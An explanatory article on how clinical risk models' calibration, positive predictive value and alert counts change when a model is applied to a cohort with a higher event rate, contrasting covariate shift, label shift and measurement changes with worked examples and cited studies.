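# Calibration and clinical alert burden when a risk model is applied to a cohort with a much higher event rate

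## Risk models, alerts and external cohorts

A clinical risk model, also called a clinical prediction model, is a formula or computer program that uses a patient's information to estimate the probability of some outcome. A diagnostic model estimates the probability that the patient already has a disease, while a prognostic model estimates the probability that something will happen within a stated time, such as death within 30 days. Doctors use these models to decide whom to scan, refer, treat or watch more closely. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024) count more than 300 models for cardiovascular disease and more than 600 for the course of covid-19.

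Every risk model is developed on a particular group of patients, its development cohort. A cohort's event rate is the share of its patients who have the outcome, or event, within a stated time. (For a condition already present, the matching figure is its prevalence.) Hospitals then run the model on other patients, and event rates vary widely between hospitals, regions and countries. Van Calster, McLernon and colleagues (2019), in *Calibration*, give the example of university hospitals, which may treat more patients with the event than regional hospitals do. When a model developed where the event is uncommon is used on patients who have it several times as often, its predicted risks can be wrong, and so can the number of alerts it sends to staff. How they go wrong depends on why the event is more common.

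### From patient data to a probability

Many clinical models use logistic regression, which assigns a weight to each patient characteristic (or "predictor"), adds the applicable weights to a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. *Prediction of intracranial findings on CT-scans by alternative modelling techniques* (van der Ploeg, Smits and colleagues, 2011) gives the full formula for one such model, which estimates the probability that a CT scan of a patient with minor head injury will show bleeding or other damage inside the skull. The constant is −4.77. A skull fracture adds 2.34, vomiting adds 0.88, and each decade of age above 16 adds 0.17.

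The sum is on the log-odds scale. The odds of an event are its probability divided by the probability that it does not happen, and the log-odds are the natural logarithm of that ratio. To get from a sum *s* back to a probability *p*:

*p* = 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*))

A 36-year-old with none of the model's other risk factors has a sum of −4.77 + 2 × 0.17 = −4.43, which converts to a risk of 1.2%. If the same patient has vomited, the sum rises to −3.55 and the risk to 2.8%. If the patient also has a skull fracture, the sum is −1.21 and the risk is 23%.

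Because the weights add up on the log-odds scale, the same 0.88 for vomiting raises the predicted risk by less than 2 percentage points in a patient without a fracture and by about 12 in a patient with one. The constant, which is the same for every patient, sets the general level of the predictions. It suits the development cohort, in which 243 of 3,181 patients (7.6%) had a finding on the scan.

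Newer models often use machine learning. The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024), a reporting guideline for prediction models, notes that machine-learning models typically do not reduce to a simple equation. This matters little here, because a deep neural network that estimates a patient's risk also outputs a number between 0 and 1, which a hospital can use in the same way.

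### From a probability to an alert

A hospital can act on predicted risks by choosing an alert threshold. The system then alerts staff about every patient whose predicted risk is at or above the threshold.

Kaiser Permanente Northern California, a health system with 21 hospitals, uses such a system on its general wards. *Automated Identification of Adults at Risk for In-Hospital Clinical Deterioration* (Escobar, Liu and colleagues, 2020) describes how it works. Every hour, a logistic regression model uses laboratory tests, vital signs, neurologic status and other data from the patient's electronic record to estimate the risk of deterioration within 12 hours. Deterioration here means an unplanned transfer to intensive care or death on the ward. A risk of 8% or more triggers an alert, which goes to specially trained nurses working remotely rather than directly to ward staff. These nurses review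 the chart and then contact a rapid-response nurse at the hospital, who assesses the patient and contacts the physician. An alert can therefore take up three people's time even if the patient was not going to deteriorate. In the data behind the model, deterioration occurred in 19,153 of 649,418 hospitalizations, about 3%.

A threshold such as 8% implies a judgment about how many false alarms are acceptable for each true case. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, explain this with a model for women with an ovarian tumor, whose surgeons must choose between advanced surgery (for a malignant tumor) and conservative surgery. Choosing advanced surgery whenever the risk of malignancy is at least 10% means accepting up to nine unnecessary advanced operations for each one on a malignant tumor. The maximum acceptable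 ratio is 19 to one at a threshold of 5% and three to two at 40%. In general, a threshold *t* implies that the harm of a false alarm is *t*/(1 − *t*) times the benefit of a true positive. Net benefit, a measure of a model's clinical usefulness, gives false positives the same weight. Van Calster and colleagues insist that the choice of threshold should rest on medical rather than statistical arguments.

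All of this assumes that 10% of patients with a predicted risk of 10% have the event. If 30% of them do, a hospital that sets its threshold at a predicted 10% has, without knowing it, set it at a true risk of 30%, or odds of seven to three against the event.

### The two-by-two table

The effect of a threshold is easiest to follow in an invented model that sorts patients into only two risk groups. In its development cohort of 1,000 patients, 900 have a predicted risk of 1% and the other 100 have a predicted risk of 41%. The predictions are correct, as 9 of the 900 and 41 of the 100 have the event. That makes 50 events, an event rate of 5%. The model scores each patient once, although real ward systems score patients repeatedly, which complicates the counting. The alert threshold is 10%, so the system alerts staff only about the 100 patients in the high-risk group.

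| | Event | No event | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Alert** (predicted risk 41%) | 41 true positives | 59 false alarms | 100 |
| **No alert** (predicted risk 1%) | 9 missed events | 891 true negatives | 900 |
| **Total** | 50 | 950 | 1,000 |

A false alarm is an alert for a patient who does not have the event within the stated time. There are 59 false alarms here.

Sensitivity is the share of patients with the event for whom the system alerted, here 41 of 50 (82%). Specificity is the share of patients without the event for whom it did not alert, here 891 of 950 (93.8%). Both measures group patients by outcome, which nobody knows when an alert fires. A nurse responding to an alert needs to know how likely the event is. The positive predictive value (PPV) gives this likelihood as the share of alerts that are true, here 41 of 100 (41%). The number needed to evaluate is one divided by the PPV,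 so staff must assess about 2.4 alerts to find one true case.

The ratio of 59 false alarms to 41 true ones is far below the nine to one that a 10% threshold allows. Nine to one is the limit for a patient right at the threshold, but everyone who sets off an alert with this model has a risk of 41%.

The same PPV also follows from a formula, which Monaghan, Rahman and colleagues (2021), in *Foundational Statistical Principles in Medical Research*, give for diagnostic tests:

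PPV = (sensitivity × event rate) / [sensitivity × event rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − event rate)]

With the numbers above, true alerts occur in 0.82 × 0.05 = 0.041 of all patients and false alarms in 0.062 × 0.95 = 0.059, so the PPV is again 0.041 / 0.100 = 41%. Every term includes the event rate, so the PPV depends on the group of patients as well as the model.

In most models, lowering the threshold catches more events but raises more false alarms. The two-group model can produce only three alert counts. Any threshold above 1% and up to 41% produces the same 100 alerts, a threshold of 1% or lower produces alerts for all 1,000 patients, and a threshold above 41% produces none.

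Researchers usually report a model's discrimination, its ability to rank patients by risk, as the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC), which doesn't require a fixed threshold. The curve plots sensitivity against 1 minus specificity at every possible threshold. The AUROC is the probability that the model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient with the event than to a randomly chosen patient without it, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect. The example has 50 × 950 = 47,500 pairs of one patient with the event and one without. The model ranks 36,531 pairs correctly and 531 the wrong way round, and the other 10,438 are ties, which gives an AUROC of 0.88.

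### Calibration

Discrimination depends only on the order of the predictions. Dividing every predicted risk in the example by 100 gives the two groups risks of 0.01% and 0.41%. The order is the same and the AUROC is still 0.88, but no patient reaches the 10% threshold, so the system never issues an alert. The problem is poor calibration, which is a lack of agreement between predicted risks and observed event frequencies. Among patients with a predicted risk of 10%, about 10 in 100 should have the event. Calibration can only be checked in groups, because a single patient either has the event or does not.

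The crudest check compares the expected number of events with the observed number. The expected number is the sum of all patients' predicted risks, which in the example is 900 × 0.01 + 100 × 0.41 = 50, the same as the observed number. The calibration intercept expresses this comparison on the log-odds scale. It is the amount one would have to add to every patient's predicted log-odds to make the expected number of events equal the observed number. The ideal is 0. A positive intercept means that the model underestimates risk on average, and a negative one that it overestimates it. Adding an intercept of 0.69, for instance, doubles the odds, which would turn a predicted 1% into about 2% and a predicted 41% into 58%.

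A model can predict the right total number of events and still give every patient the wrong risk. Suppose that 18 of the 900 low-risk patients had the event instead of the predicted 9, and 32 of the 100 high-risk patients instead of the predicted 41. There are still 50 events and the calibration intercept is still 0, but the true risks are 2% and 32%, closer together than the predicted 1% and 41%. The calibration slope detects this by comparing the spread of the true risks with the spread of the predicted ones, in log-odds. Here it is about 0.74. A slope below 1 means that predictions are too extreme, so they are too high for patients at high risk and too low for patients at low risk. A slope above 1 means that they are not extreme enough. Slopes below 1 are common when researchers have fitted a model too closely to a small development cohort, including its chance patterns.

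A calibration plot shows details that the intercept and slope can hide. It plots predicted risk on the horizontal axis against the observed share of patients with the event on the vertical axis, with a diagonal line marking perfect agreement. Where the model's curve runs above the diagonal, events are more frequent than predicted, so the predicted risks are too low; where it runs below, they are too high. The two-group model would appear as two points on the diagonal, at 1% and 41%.

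Many researchers plot a model's predicted risks against observed outcomes as about ten grouped points. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, object that grouping can hide errors, especially at high predicted risks, where one point may represent patients with very different predictions. They recommend a smooth curve fitted to the individual data, with a confidence interval, and the distribution of predicted risks plotted underneath to show how many patients support each part of the curve. Calibration near the alert threshold deserves the closest look because errors there can change which patients are flagged. With a threshold of 10%, a system will miss patients it should flag if the model predicts 8% when their true risk is 15%, whereas predicting 70% when the true risk is 50% will probably not change what staff do.

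Reliable calibration curves also need many events. Van Calster and colleagues (2019) cite a suggested minimum of 200 patients with the event and 200 without, far more than the 50 events in the example.

A model with a perfect calibration plot can still be wrong about individual patients' risks. The 100 patients with a predicted risk of 41% could be 50 whose true risk is 20% and 50 whose true risk is 62% because of a factor not included in the model. Forty-one of them would still have the event, so the point would still lie on the diagonal. But at a hospital that received mostly the higher-risk patients, a prediction of 41% would be much too low.

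### The same model in another hospital

Researchers usually first test a model by internal validation, using patients from the same population as the development cohort. This can expose predictions that are too extreme, but it barely tests whether predicted risks are too high or too low overall, because the average prediction in that population matches the event rate almost automatically. Testing the overall level requires an external cohort, meaning patients from another place, period or setting. Researchers apply the model to this cohort without refitting it and compare its predictions with the observed outcomes. A model whose coefficients and alert threshold are left unchanged is called a frozen model. Riley and colleagues expect some miscalibration in any such test, and more of it when the new patients differ more from the original ones, including in their event rate.

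Suppose a second hospital has an event rate of 25%, so that 250 of every 1,000 patients will have the event, compared with 50 in the first hospital. If it uses the two-group model unchanged, a patient whose data gave a predicted risk of 1% in the first hospital would still get 1%, and the alert still fires at 10%. In the first hospital, the model produced 41 true alerts, 59 false alarms and 9 missed events per 1,000 patients. The counts in the second depend on why its event rate is higher, because the rate alone does not determine how many patients fall in the high-risk group or how often patients in each group have the event. The second hospital may receive more high-risk patients, each with the same risk as before (covariate shift). Or the event may have become more common while patients with it, and patients without it, look the same as they used to (label shift).

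## Why the event rate can be higher in the new cohort

A cohort's event rate depends on its mix of patients and on the risk of each kind of patient. In the two-group model's development cohort, 90% of patients had a risk of 1% and 10% had a risk of 41%, which gives an event rate of 5%. If X is the data the model uses about a patient and Y is the outcome, then P(X) describes the mix of patients, and P(Y|X) is the risk for patients with particular data. Dividing the same cohort by outcome instead gives P(Y), the event rate, and P(X|Y), the distribution of X among patients with the event and, separately, among those without it.

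A risk model estimates P(Y|X) in its development cohort. Covariate shift, label shift, a real change in risk and a change in measurement can each raise the event rate from 5% to 25%, but they leave different distributions unchanged.

### Covariate shift and label shift

Under covariate shift, P(X) changes and P(Y|X) stays fixed. *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix* (van Amsterdam, 2025) gives the example of a model that predicts cardiovascular events over ten years from age and diabetes. If researchers develop the model in general practice and apply it in a diabetes clinic, far more of the patients have diabetes and the event rate is higher, but a 60-year-old with diabetes may have the same risk in both places. In the two-group example, covariate shift raises the event rate to 25% if 600 of every 1,000 patients are in the high-risk group instead of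 100, because 600 × 0.41 + 400 × 0.01 = 250 events per 1,000 patients.

Under label shift, P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) stays fixed. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) lists seasonal patterns and public health measures among the usual causes. During an influenza wave, for instance, more of the patients who come in with a cough have influenza, but patients with and without influenza each look much as they did before. In the second hospital, 82% of patients with the event (205 of 250) and 6.2% of those without it (about 47 of 750) would still fall into the high-risk group, so the group has about 252 patients rather than 600. P(Y|X) must change, because the high-risk group now contains five times as many patients with the event and slightly fewer without it. About 81% of the group have the event, up from 41%.

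### Changed risk and changed measurement

Patients can also be at higher risk than earlier patients with the same recorded data because of something the model does not include. *Against reflexive recalibration* (Swaminathan, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) collects cases in which researchers looked for the cause of poor calibration. One concerns CHARGE-AF, a model for the risk of atrial fibrillation (an irregular heart rhythm) that was developed on a community cohort with a low baseline risk. Other researchers found that it underestimated risk in stroke patients at an academic hospital, which they attributed to the higher underlying risk of such patients.

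Treatment also changes P(Y|X). A model for chronic heart and metabolic disease, built on data from 1989 to 2005, predicted too many cases in an Australian cohort from 2004 to 2012, when more people were taking statins and blood pressure drugs. If care were worse in the new cohort than in the development cohort, the model would predict too few cases.

When risk changes in this way, P(Y|X) changes and P(X|Y) usually does too, but P(X) may stay fixed. The hidden difference would have to be very large to explain an event rate five times as high by itself. If the second hospital had the same mix of 900 low-risk and 100 high-risk patients, 150 of the low-risk patients would have to have the event even if all 100 high-risk patients had it. Those 150 would be 17% of a group with a predicted risk of 1%.

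The remaining possibility is that the patients are no different but their outcomes are recorded differently. The relation between X and the recorded outcome then changes, even though X's relation to the patient's true condition does not. *Causal Transfer in Medical Image Analysis* (2026) classifies new diagnostic criteria and outcome definitions as "concept shift", which it ranks as the most severe form of distribution shift. Swaminathan and colleagues describe a prostate cancer model that underestimated risk in later cohorts, after urologists had gone from six tissue cores per biopsy to 12 and pathologists had changed their grading so that more tumors counted as high-grade.

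The criteria used to label a condition can greatly affect its recorded rate. *Systematic benchmark of reduced-lead configurations for 12-lead ECG reconstruction* reports that 23.5% of the recordings in the Chapman electrocardiogram database are labeled with hypertrophy (thickened heart muscle), compared with 12.2% in the PTB-XL database, because Chapman's labels include a criterion based on voltage alone. Myocardial infarction has a lower rate in Chapman than in PTB-XL, at 4.3% compared with 25.1%.

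The event rate also depends on who gets tested. *Beyond the Training Distribution* (2026) uses intensive care records in which an outcome appears only if a clinician ordered the relevant laboratory test. If clinicians mostly test the patients they are worried about, the event rate will be higher among tested patients than among all patients. The paper applies a fixed model from one hospital to three others and shows that correcting for only the change in patients, or only the selective testing, can misrepresent the model's performance when both are present.

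Researchers can also create label shift by sampling. Suppose that, to save work, they keep all 50 patients from the first hospital who had the event but only a random 150 of the 950 who didn't. This raises the event rate in their dataset from 5% to 25% without changing P(X|Y) or any patient's risk.

Differences in recording also affect the predictors. In the prostate cancer example, the research protocol required staff to ask every participant about family history, whereas clinic staff tended to note it only when a relative's cancer had been aggressive. A recorded family history therefore meant a higher risk in the clinic than in the research cohort. *Prediction of Survival Outcomes under Clinical Presence Shift* (2025) treats changes in what staff record, and when, as a separate kind of shift that alters both the observed P(X) and P(Y|X).

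### Why diagnosis and prognosis may differ

Van Amsterdam argues that the direction of cause and effect suggests which shift to expect. According to a principle in the theory of causation, how causes produce effects does not depend on how common the causes are, so moving from one clinic to another should change how common the causes are but not how they produce effects.

In diagnosis, the disease (Y) typically causes the findings (X). A specialist stroke center receives more patients with strokes than an ordinary hospital does, but a stroke should look the same on a brain scan in both. This is called label shift, because P(Y) changes and P(X|Y) does not. In prognosis, the patient's present characteristics (X) are typically among the causes of a later outcome (Y). The change is then in P(X), while P(Y|X) stays the same, which is called covariate shift.

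Two theorems give the consequences:

- **Calibration under covariate shift.** If a model gives the correct risk for every combination of patient data, and P(Y|X) stays fixed, the model remains perfectly calibrated in the new cohort. The proof is short. The error is zero for every kind of patient, so the average error is zero in any mix of them. The new cohort must not contain kinds of patients that were absent from the old one.
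- **Discrimination under label shift.** If P(X|Y) stays fixed, then sensitivity and specificity stay the same at every threshold, and so does the AUROC. Sensitivity involves only patients with the event and specificity only patients without it, so changing the ratio between the two groups affects neither.

A perfect calibration plot is not enough to meet the first theorem's requirements, because the model may have errors that cancel out only in the original mix of patients. The theorem also does not guarantee that discrimination will stay the same. With 600 high-risk and 400 low-risk patients, the two-group model remains perfectly calibrated, but its sensitivity rises from 82% to 98%, its specificity falls from 94% to 53%, and its AUROC falls from 0.88 to 0.76.

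Van Amsterdam illustrates the theorems with simulated patients in a screening program, a general practice and a hospital. For the diagnostic model, 20%, 33% and 50% of patients in these settings have the disease. A single test result averages 1 in patients with the disease and 0 in the others, with the same spread everywhere. For the prognostic model, the settings differ in how patients' true risks are distributed. Van Amsterdam trained each type of model in each setting and tested it in all three. The diagnostic models kept their discrimination and lost calibration, and the prognostic models did the reverse. These results were guaranteed because the simulation builds in the theorems' assumptions. The parameters for the prognostic model also show that discrimination can change even when the event rate does not, since they give an average risk of 33% in both the general practice and the hospital,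 but the hospital patients' risks vary less.

Van Amsterdam used 1,170 external validations of 342 models from a published review of cardiovascular prediction models, and calculated how much of its advantage over chance each model had gained or lost. A fall in AUROC from 0.80 to 0.70, for example, is a loss of one third, because chance is 0.50. These changes varied more for prognostic models than for diagnostic ones, as the theory predicts, with about 8.2 times the variance (95% confidence interval 3.4 to 15.1). But only 16 of the validations were of diagnostic models, and they covered just 11 models. The review contained no usable measurements of calibration, so Van Amsterdam could not test the prediction that prognostic models keep their calibration.

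The theory has limits, most of which van Amsterdam acknowledges. Many diagnostic models include causes of the disease, such as age, alongside its effects. Calibration can also fail when a variable outside the model differs between settings, as in the stroke patients with CHARGE-AF. Sometimes a third factor causes both the predictor and the outcome. Yellow fingers predict lung cancer because smoking causes both, so if one clinic has more smokers than another, P(Y|X) and P(X|Y) may both differ between them.

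It can be hard to tell whether a model's inputs cause the label or result from it. Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether editing the image beforehand could have changed the label. Altering a photograph of a skin lesion would not change the biopsy result, so the disease is the cause and the image the effect. It might well change a dermatologist's label of "suspicious" based on the lesion's appearance, so there the image is the cause. With labels taken from radiology reports, the answer is unclear because the radiologist may also have seen blood tests. Early-warning models on hospital wards are also mixed. They are prognostic because they predict a future event, but a fever or fast pulse may be the effect of an infection that is already present.

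### The spectrum effect

Patients with a disease often look different where the disease is more common, which pure label shift rules out. Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin (2016) explain in *The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* that many diseases are a matter of degree. For example, doctors diagnose diabetes when blood glucose exceeds a cut-off, and measurement error is most likely to misclassify people close to it. The accuracy of a test therefore depends on how many people are close to the cut-off and on which side.

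One simulation moved a whole population's values upward while keeping the cut-off in place. As prevalence rose from about 2% to about 50%, specificity fell because more of the people without the disease had values just below the cut-off. Sensitivity rose because more of the people with the disease had values well above it. Each measure varied by about 30%. Another simulation used a population with two well-separated groups. At 20% prevalence, sensitivity and specificity were 98% and 99%, compared with 85% and 95% in the first simulation.

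In real tests, too, specificity tends to be lower where prevalence is higher. Usher-Smith and colleagues cite a review of 23 meta-analyses, about a third of which found a statistically significant association between prevalence and sensitivity or specificity. In the pooled results, specificity fell by 0.1 to 0.5 percentage points for each percentage-point increase in prevalence. Across 6,909 diagnostic accuracy studies from Cochrane reviews, higher prevalence was associated with lower specificity and higher sensitivity. These are associations, and prevalence itself probably doesn't change how a test performs. Referral, for instance, can bring a clinic more people with the disease and more people with conditions that resemble it.

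At these rates, specificity would fall by 2 to 10 points as the event rate rose from 5% to 25%. A 2-point drop alone would take the two-group model's specificity from 93.8% to 91.8%, increasing the share of event-free patients who set off an alert by about a third. Even a 10-point drop, though, is much smaller than the 41 points the model loses under pure covariate shift. Label shift seems to be a reasonable first approximation for many diagnostic tests, but it probably underestimates false alarms.

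### One sepsis model under three definitions

Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has no single definitive test, and hospitals count it in several ways. Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, measured how the choice of definition affects the performance of a model from Epic, a supplier of electronic health records. They had trained the model on their own health system's data, using the Sepsis-3 definition. In 2024 it scored patients in the system's hospitals every 15 minutes, but clinicians did not see the scores. Dutta and colleagues then compared the scores from 198,494 hospital encounters with three definitions: Sepsis-3, which researchers commonly use; SEP-1, the basis for quality reporting by US hospitals; and the Adult Sepsis Event, designed for public health surveillance.

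| Definition | Encounters with sepsis | Event rate | AUROC | PPV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | 5,832 | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% |
| Adult Sepsis Event | 3,881 | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% |
| SEP-1 | 2,366 | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% |

The patients and the model are the same in every row, yet the event rate under Sepsis-3 is about two and a half times that under SEP-1. The PPVs come from more than one alert threshold. The Sepsis-3 figure is from a threshold of 9 on the model's 100-point scale, which 21.2% of encounters reached. The SEP-1 figure of 6.8% must come from a higher threshold, because at 9 it would imply more true alerts than there were SEP-1 cases in the whole study. But the PPV was highest under Sepsis-3 at every threshold the researchers examined.

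The event rate also depends on whether a study counts encounters or predictions. Dutta and colleagues reported the area under the precision-recall curve, which summarizes a model's PPV over all levels of sensitivity. For Sepsis-3, it was 0.24 when they counted each encounter once and 0.05 when they counted every prediction separately and asked whether sepsis followed within 24 hours. A patient who develops sepsis on the fifth day has hundreds of earlier predictions that were not followed by sepsis within a day, so the event rate is much lower per prediction than per encounter. Comparing a study that counts encounters with one that counts predictions can therefore show a large difference in event rate that is not due to the patients.

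The same data show a difference that does come from the patients. Emergency departments sort arrivals by urgency, and under Sepsis-3 the event rate was 0.1% among "less urgent" patients, 1.8% among "urgent", 5.0% among "emergent" and 18.2% among those needing immediate care. The AUROC fell as urgency rose, from 0.95 to 0.88, 0.86 and 0.74. Dutta and colleagues saw a similar decline from the emergency department to the wards and then to intensive care, and they attribute it to the patients becoming more alike. When nearly everyone is very ill, it is hard to rank patients by risk. Their paper also describes AUROC as independent of incidence, which holds under label shift but not across these triage groups.

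### Telling the causes apart

Researchers can identify some causes without statistics by checking whether the two cohorts used the same outcome definition, time window and unit of analysis, and whether every patient had the same chance of being tested. They need to resolve these differences first, because they can be mistaken for any of the other causes.

If outcomes are available in both cohorts, the definitions of the shifts suggest direct comparisons. Under label shift, patients with the event should have the same distribution of predicted risks in both cohorts, and so should patients without it. Under covariate shift, patients with the same predicted risk should have the event equally often in both. (The second check is reliable only if patients with the same predicted risk also have the same true risk.)

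A simpler check uses only the AUROC. Label shift leaves the AUROC unchanged, so a changed AUROC rules label shift out, as Tasche (2025) points out in *Recalibrating Binary Probabilistic Classifiers*, a paper written mainly with credit risk in mind. By this criterion, the differences between Dutta and colleagues' urgency groups cannot be label shift. An unchanged AUROC does not confirm label shift, because it is compatible with other causes. In small cohorts the AUROC also varies by chance, so a small difference is only weak evidence against label shift.

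Nieboer, van der Ploeg and Steyerberg (2016), in *Assessing Discriminative Performance at External Validation of Clinical Prediction Models*, show that an unchanged AUROC can hide worse predictions. In one of their simulations, the AUROC was 0.92 in both cohorts. Patients in the new cohort differed more from each other, which makes ranking them by risk easier, but the predictor had a weaker effect, which makes it harder. To separate the two influences, they calculate the AUROC expected in the new cohort if all the predicted risks were correct. This was 0.96, so the model was performing worse than it should. In another simulation, the new patients were more alike and the predictor's effect was unchanged. The AUROC fell to 0.88, close to the 0.89 expected from correct predictions, so the change in patients explained almost all of the fall.

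They also compared observed and expected AUROCs for a model that predicts death within six months of a traumatic brain injury. The expected AUROC is the value the model would have in a cohort if its predictions there were correct. The model's AUROC was 0.71 in its development cohort. In one external cohort it was 0.68, close to the expected 0.69, which suggests that the mix of patients explains the drop. In another it was 0.69, below the expected 0.77, which suggests that the model's coefficients did not fit that cohort. AUROC measures only how well a model ranks patients, so these comparisons can miss an error in the overall level of risk. Detecting that error requires the calibration intercept.

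Researchers can also train a second model to predict which cohort a patient came from. If it does no better than chance, the recorded characteristics are similar in both cohorts. *The MAGENTA Model for Individual Prediction of In-Hospital Mortality* reports this test for a model predicting death in patients hospitalized with a flare-up of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease. The second model had an AUROC of 0.65, which indicates a moderate difference between the cohorts. Predicted risks were higher on average and more spread out in the new cohort. The wider spread should have made patients easier to rank, but the mortality model's AUROC fell from 0.82 to 0.75, and the model predicted about a third more deaths than occurred. A change in the mix of patients alone cannot explain this. The original coefficients may have been too extreme, or patients with the same recorded characteristics may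 have had a lower risk of death in the new cohort.

Real cohorts often combine several causes. *Correcting for case-mix shift when developing clinical prediction models* (Elayan, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) corrects for covariate shift in a Swedish registry of 166,394 heart attack patients, but it also needed a separate adjustment because the event rate had shifted over time. To separate label shift from other causes of a performance gap between two groups, *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (2025) reweights patients with and without the event so that both groups have the same event rate. It attributes the remaining gap to the other causes.

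No such calculation can distinguish a real change in risk from a change in measurement, because both change P(Y|X) in the data. For example, members of the Australian cohort in which the heart and metabolic disease model overestimated risk were more likely to take statins, but the study also defined cardiovascular disease differently from the development data. Swaminathan and colleagues argue that finding the cause in such cases requires knowing how clinicians treated the patients and recorded their outcomes.

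## What a higher event rate does to predicted risks

Suppose that the second hospital's event rate is 25% because of label shift. Bayes' rule, which relates the probability of the event given a patient's data to the probability of the data given the event, then fixes the error in every prediction. In terms of odds, the rule is:

P(Y=1|X) / P(Y=0|X) = [P(X|Y=1) / P(X|Y=0)] × [P(Y=1) / P(Y=0)]

The left side is the odds of the event for a patient with data X. The last factor is the odds of the event in the whole cohort. The factor before it is the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more common data X are among patients with the event than among patients without it. In the first hospital, 82% of patients with the event and 6.2% of the others were in the high-risk group, so the likelihood ratio was 13.2. The cohort's odds were 50 to 950, or 0.053. Multiplying the two gives odds of about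 0.69, which correspond to the model's predicted risk of 41%.

Label shift leaves P(X|Y) alone, so the likelihood ratio stays at 13.2 and only the last factor changes. Therefore:

true odds = predicted odds × (new event odds / old event odds)

An event rate of 5% means odds of 1 to 19, and a rate of 25% means odds of 1 to 3, which are 19/3, or 6.33, times as high. Multiplying the odds for a predicted risk of 41% by 6.33 raises them from 0.69 to 4.40, a true risk of 81%. By the same calculation, a predicted risk of 1% corresponds to a true risk of 6%.

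The factor of 6.33 multiplies odds, not probabilities. Small risks rise about sixfold, while large ones have little room to rise, so a predicted 80% is really 96%. The error in percentage points is greatest for risks in between, where a predicted 10% is really 41% and a predicted 28% is really 71%.

The frozen model's average prediction rises from 5% to 11% because it now places 252 patients per 1,000 in the high-risk group instead of 100. The event rate is five times what it was, but the number of events is only 2.3 times the number predicted (250 versus 111 per 1,000 patients) because the predictions also rose.

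Multiplying the odds by 6.33 adds its natural logarithm, 1.85, to the log-odds. Every patient needs the same addition, so the calibration intercept is 1.85 and the slope is 1. *ARMD-Predict* (Nateghi Haredasht, Marshall and colleagues, 2026) uses the formula in this form for models that predict whether an infection will resist a given antibiotic. It subtracts the log-odds of resistance in the training data and adds the log-odds at the local hospital.

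The formula was tested in 20 comparisons, each using a model trained on three of four US hospital systems and applied to the fourth. It reduced the calibration error, measured here as the average gap between predicted and observed risk across ten bands of predicted risk, in 15 of the 20. It also reduced the error in four of the five comparisons where the local resistance rate differed from the training rate by at least 3 percentage points. The formula used the actual resistance rate of the test data, which a hospital would have to estimate. Another test resampled the data to a resistance rate of 40% while preserving the distribution of scores among resistant and among susceptible cases, so label shift held by construction. In that test, the formula reduced the median error from 0.20 to 0.06.

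Adjusting the predictions for the higher event rate did not reduce the calibration error to zero, probably because the formula carries over any error the model already had. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* notes that this error stays the same size in log-odds but may grow or shrink as a probability. For example, if a model predicts 1% for patients whose true risk was 2% in the development cohort and is 11% in the new one, the formula raises the prediction to 6%, so the error grows from one percentage point to five.

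The same arithmetic applies in reverse when developers include extra patients with a rare event to balance their training data. *Preventing dataset shift from breaking machine-learning biomarkers* (2021) describes this as an even more common source of label shift than a change in prevalence. If half the patients in the training data had the event, but only 5% do where the model is used, the model will predict 50% for a patient whose risk is 5%. The paper adds that the correction may matter little when patients with and without the event are easy to tell apart.

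### The same event rate without the error

If the second hospital's 25% event rate comes from covariate shift instead, the model's predictions stay correct. It predicts 250 events per 1,000 patients, and 250 occur. So a patient with a predicted risk of 41% can have a true risk of 41% in one hospital and 81% in another, even though both hospitals use the same model and have the same event rate.

The model stays correct only if it was right across its whole range. In the earlier version of the example where the predictions were too extreme (1% and 41%, when the true risks were 2% and 32%), the errors canceled out only in the development cohort. In a hospital with 600 high-risk patients per 1,000, that model predicts 250 events, but only 200 occur. The model now predicts too much risk, even though the event rate has risen from 5% to 20% and each kind of patient has the same risk as before.

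### Reading the intercept and slope together

To estimate the calibration slope, researchers fit a line on the log-odds scale. *External validation of clinical prediction models* gives the usual form, which amounts to:

log-odds of the true risk = *a* + *b* × predicted log-odds

Here *b* is the slope. The constant *a* is easy to confuse with the calibration intercept, which is the average error of the predictions and is estimated with *b* fixed at 1. If *b* is not fixed, *a* is the error for a patient with a predicted risk of 50%, whose log-odds are 0. A cohort with a rare event may contain hardly any such patients. The two numbers agree when the slope is 1 but may differ widely when it is not.

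| Two-group model | True risk when 1% predicted | True risk when 41% predicted | Calibration intercept | Slope *b* | Constant *a* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct predictions, then covariate shift to 25% | 1% | 41% | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Correct predictions, then label shift to 25% | 6% | 81% | 1.85 | 1 | 1.85 |
| Predictions too extreme, event rate still 5% | 2% | 32% | 0 | 0.74 | −0.48 |
| Predictions too extreme, then covariate shift to 20% | 2% | 32% | −0.35 | 0.74 | −0.48 |
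| Predictions too extreme, then label shift to 25% | 11% | 75% | 2.20 | 0.74 | 1.36 |

When label shift alone raises the event rate, the calibration slope is still 1 even though every predicted risk is too low. Stevens and Poppe (2018), in *The calibration slope does not necessarily measure calibration*, found that 30 of 40 papers that used the slope explicitly interpreted it as a measure of calibration.

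According to *Risk prediction models for selection of lung cancer screening candidates*, a slope below 1 means that low predictions are too low and high ones too high, provided that the predictions are about right on average. When overfitting makes predictions too extreme and label shift occurs as well, the slope is still 0.74, but a patient with a predicted risk of 41% has a true risk of 75%, so the high predictions are too low as well. The intercept also no longer matches the change in event rate. It is 2.20 as an average error and 1.36 as the constant *a*, although the event odds rose by the same factor as before.

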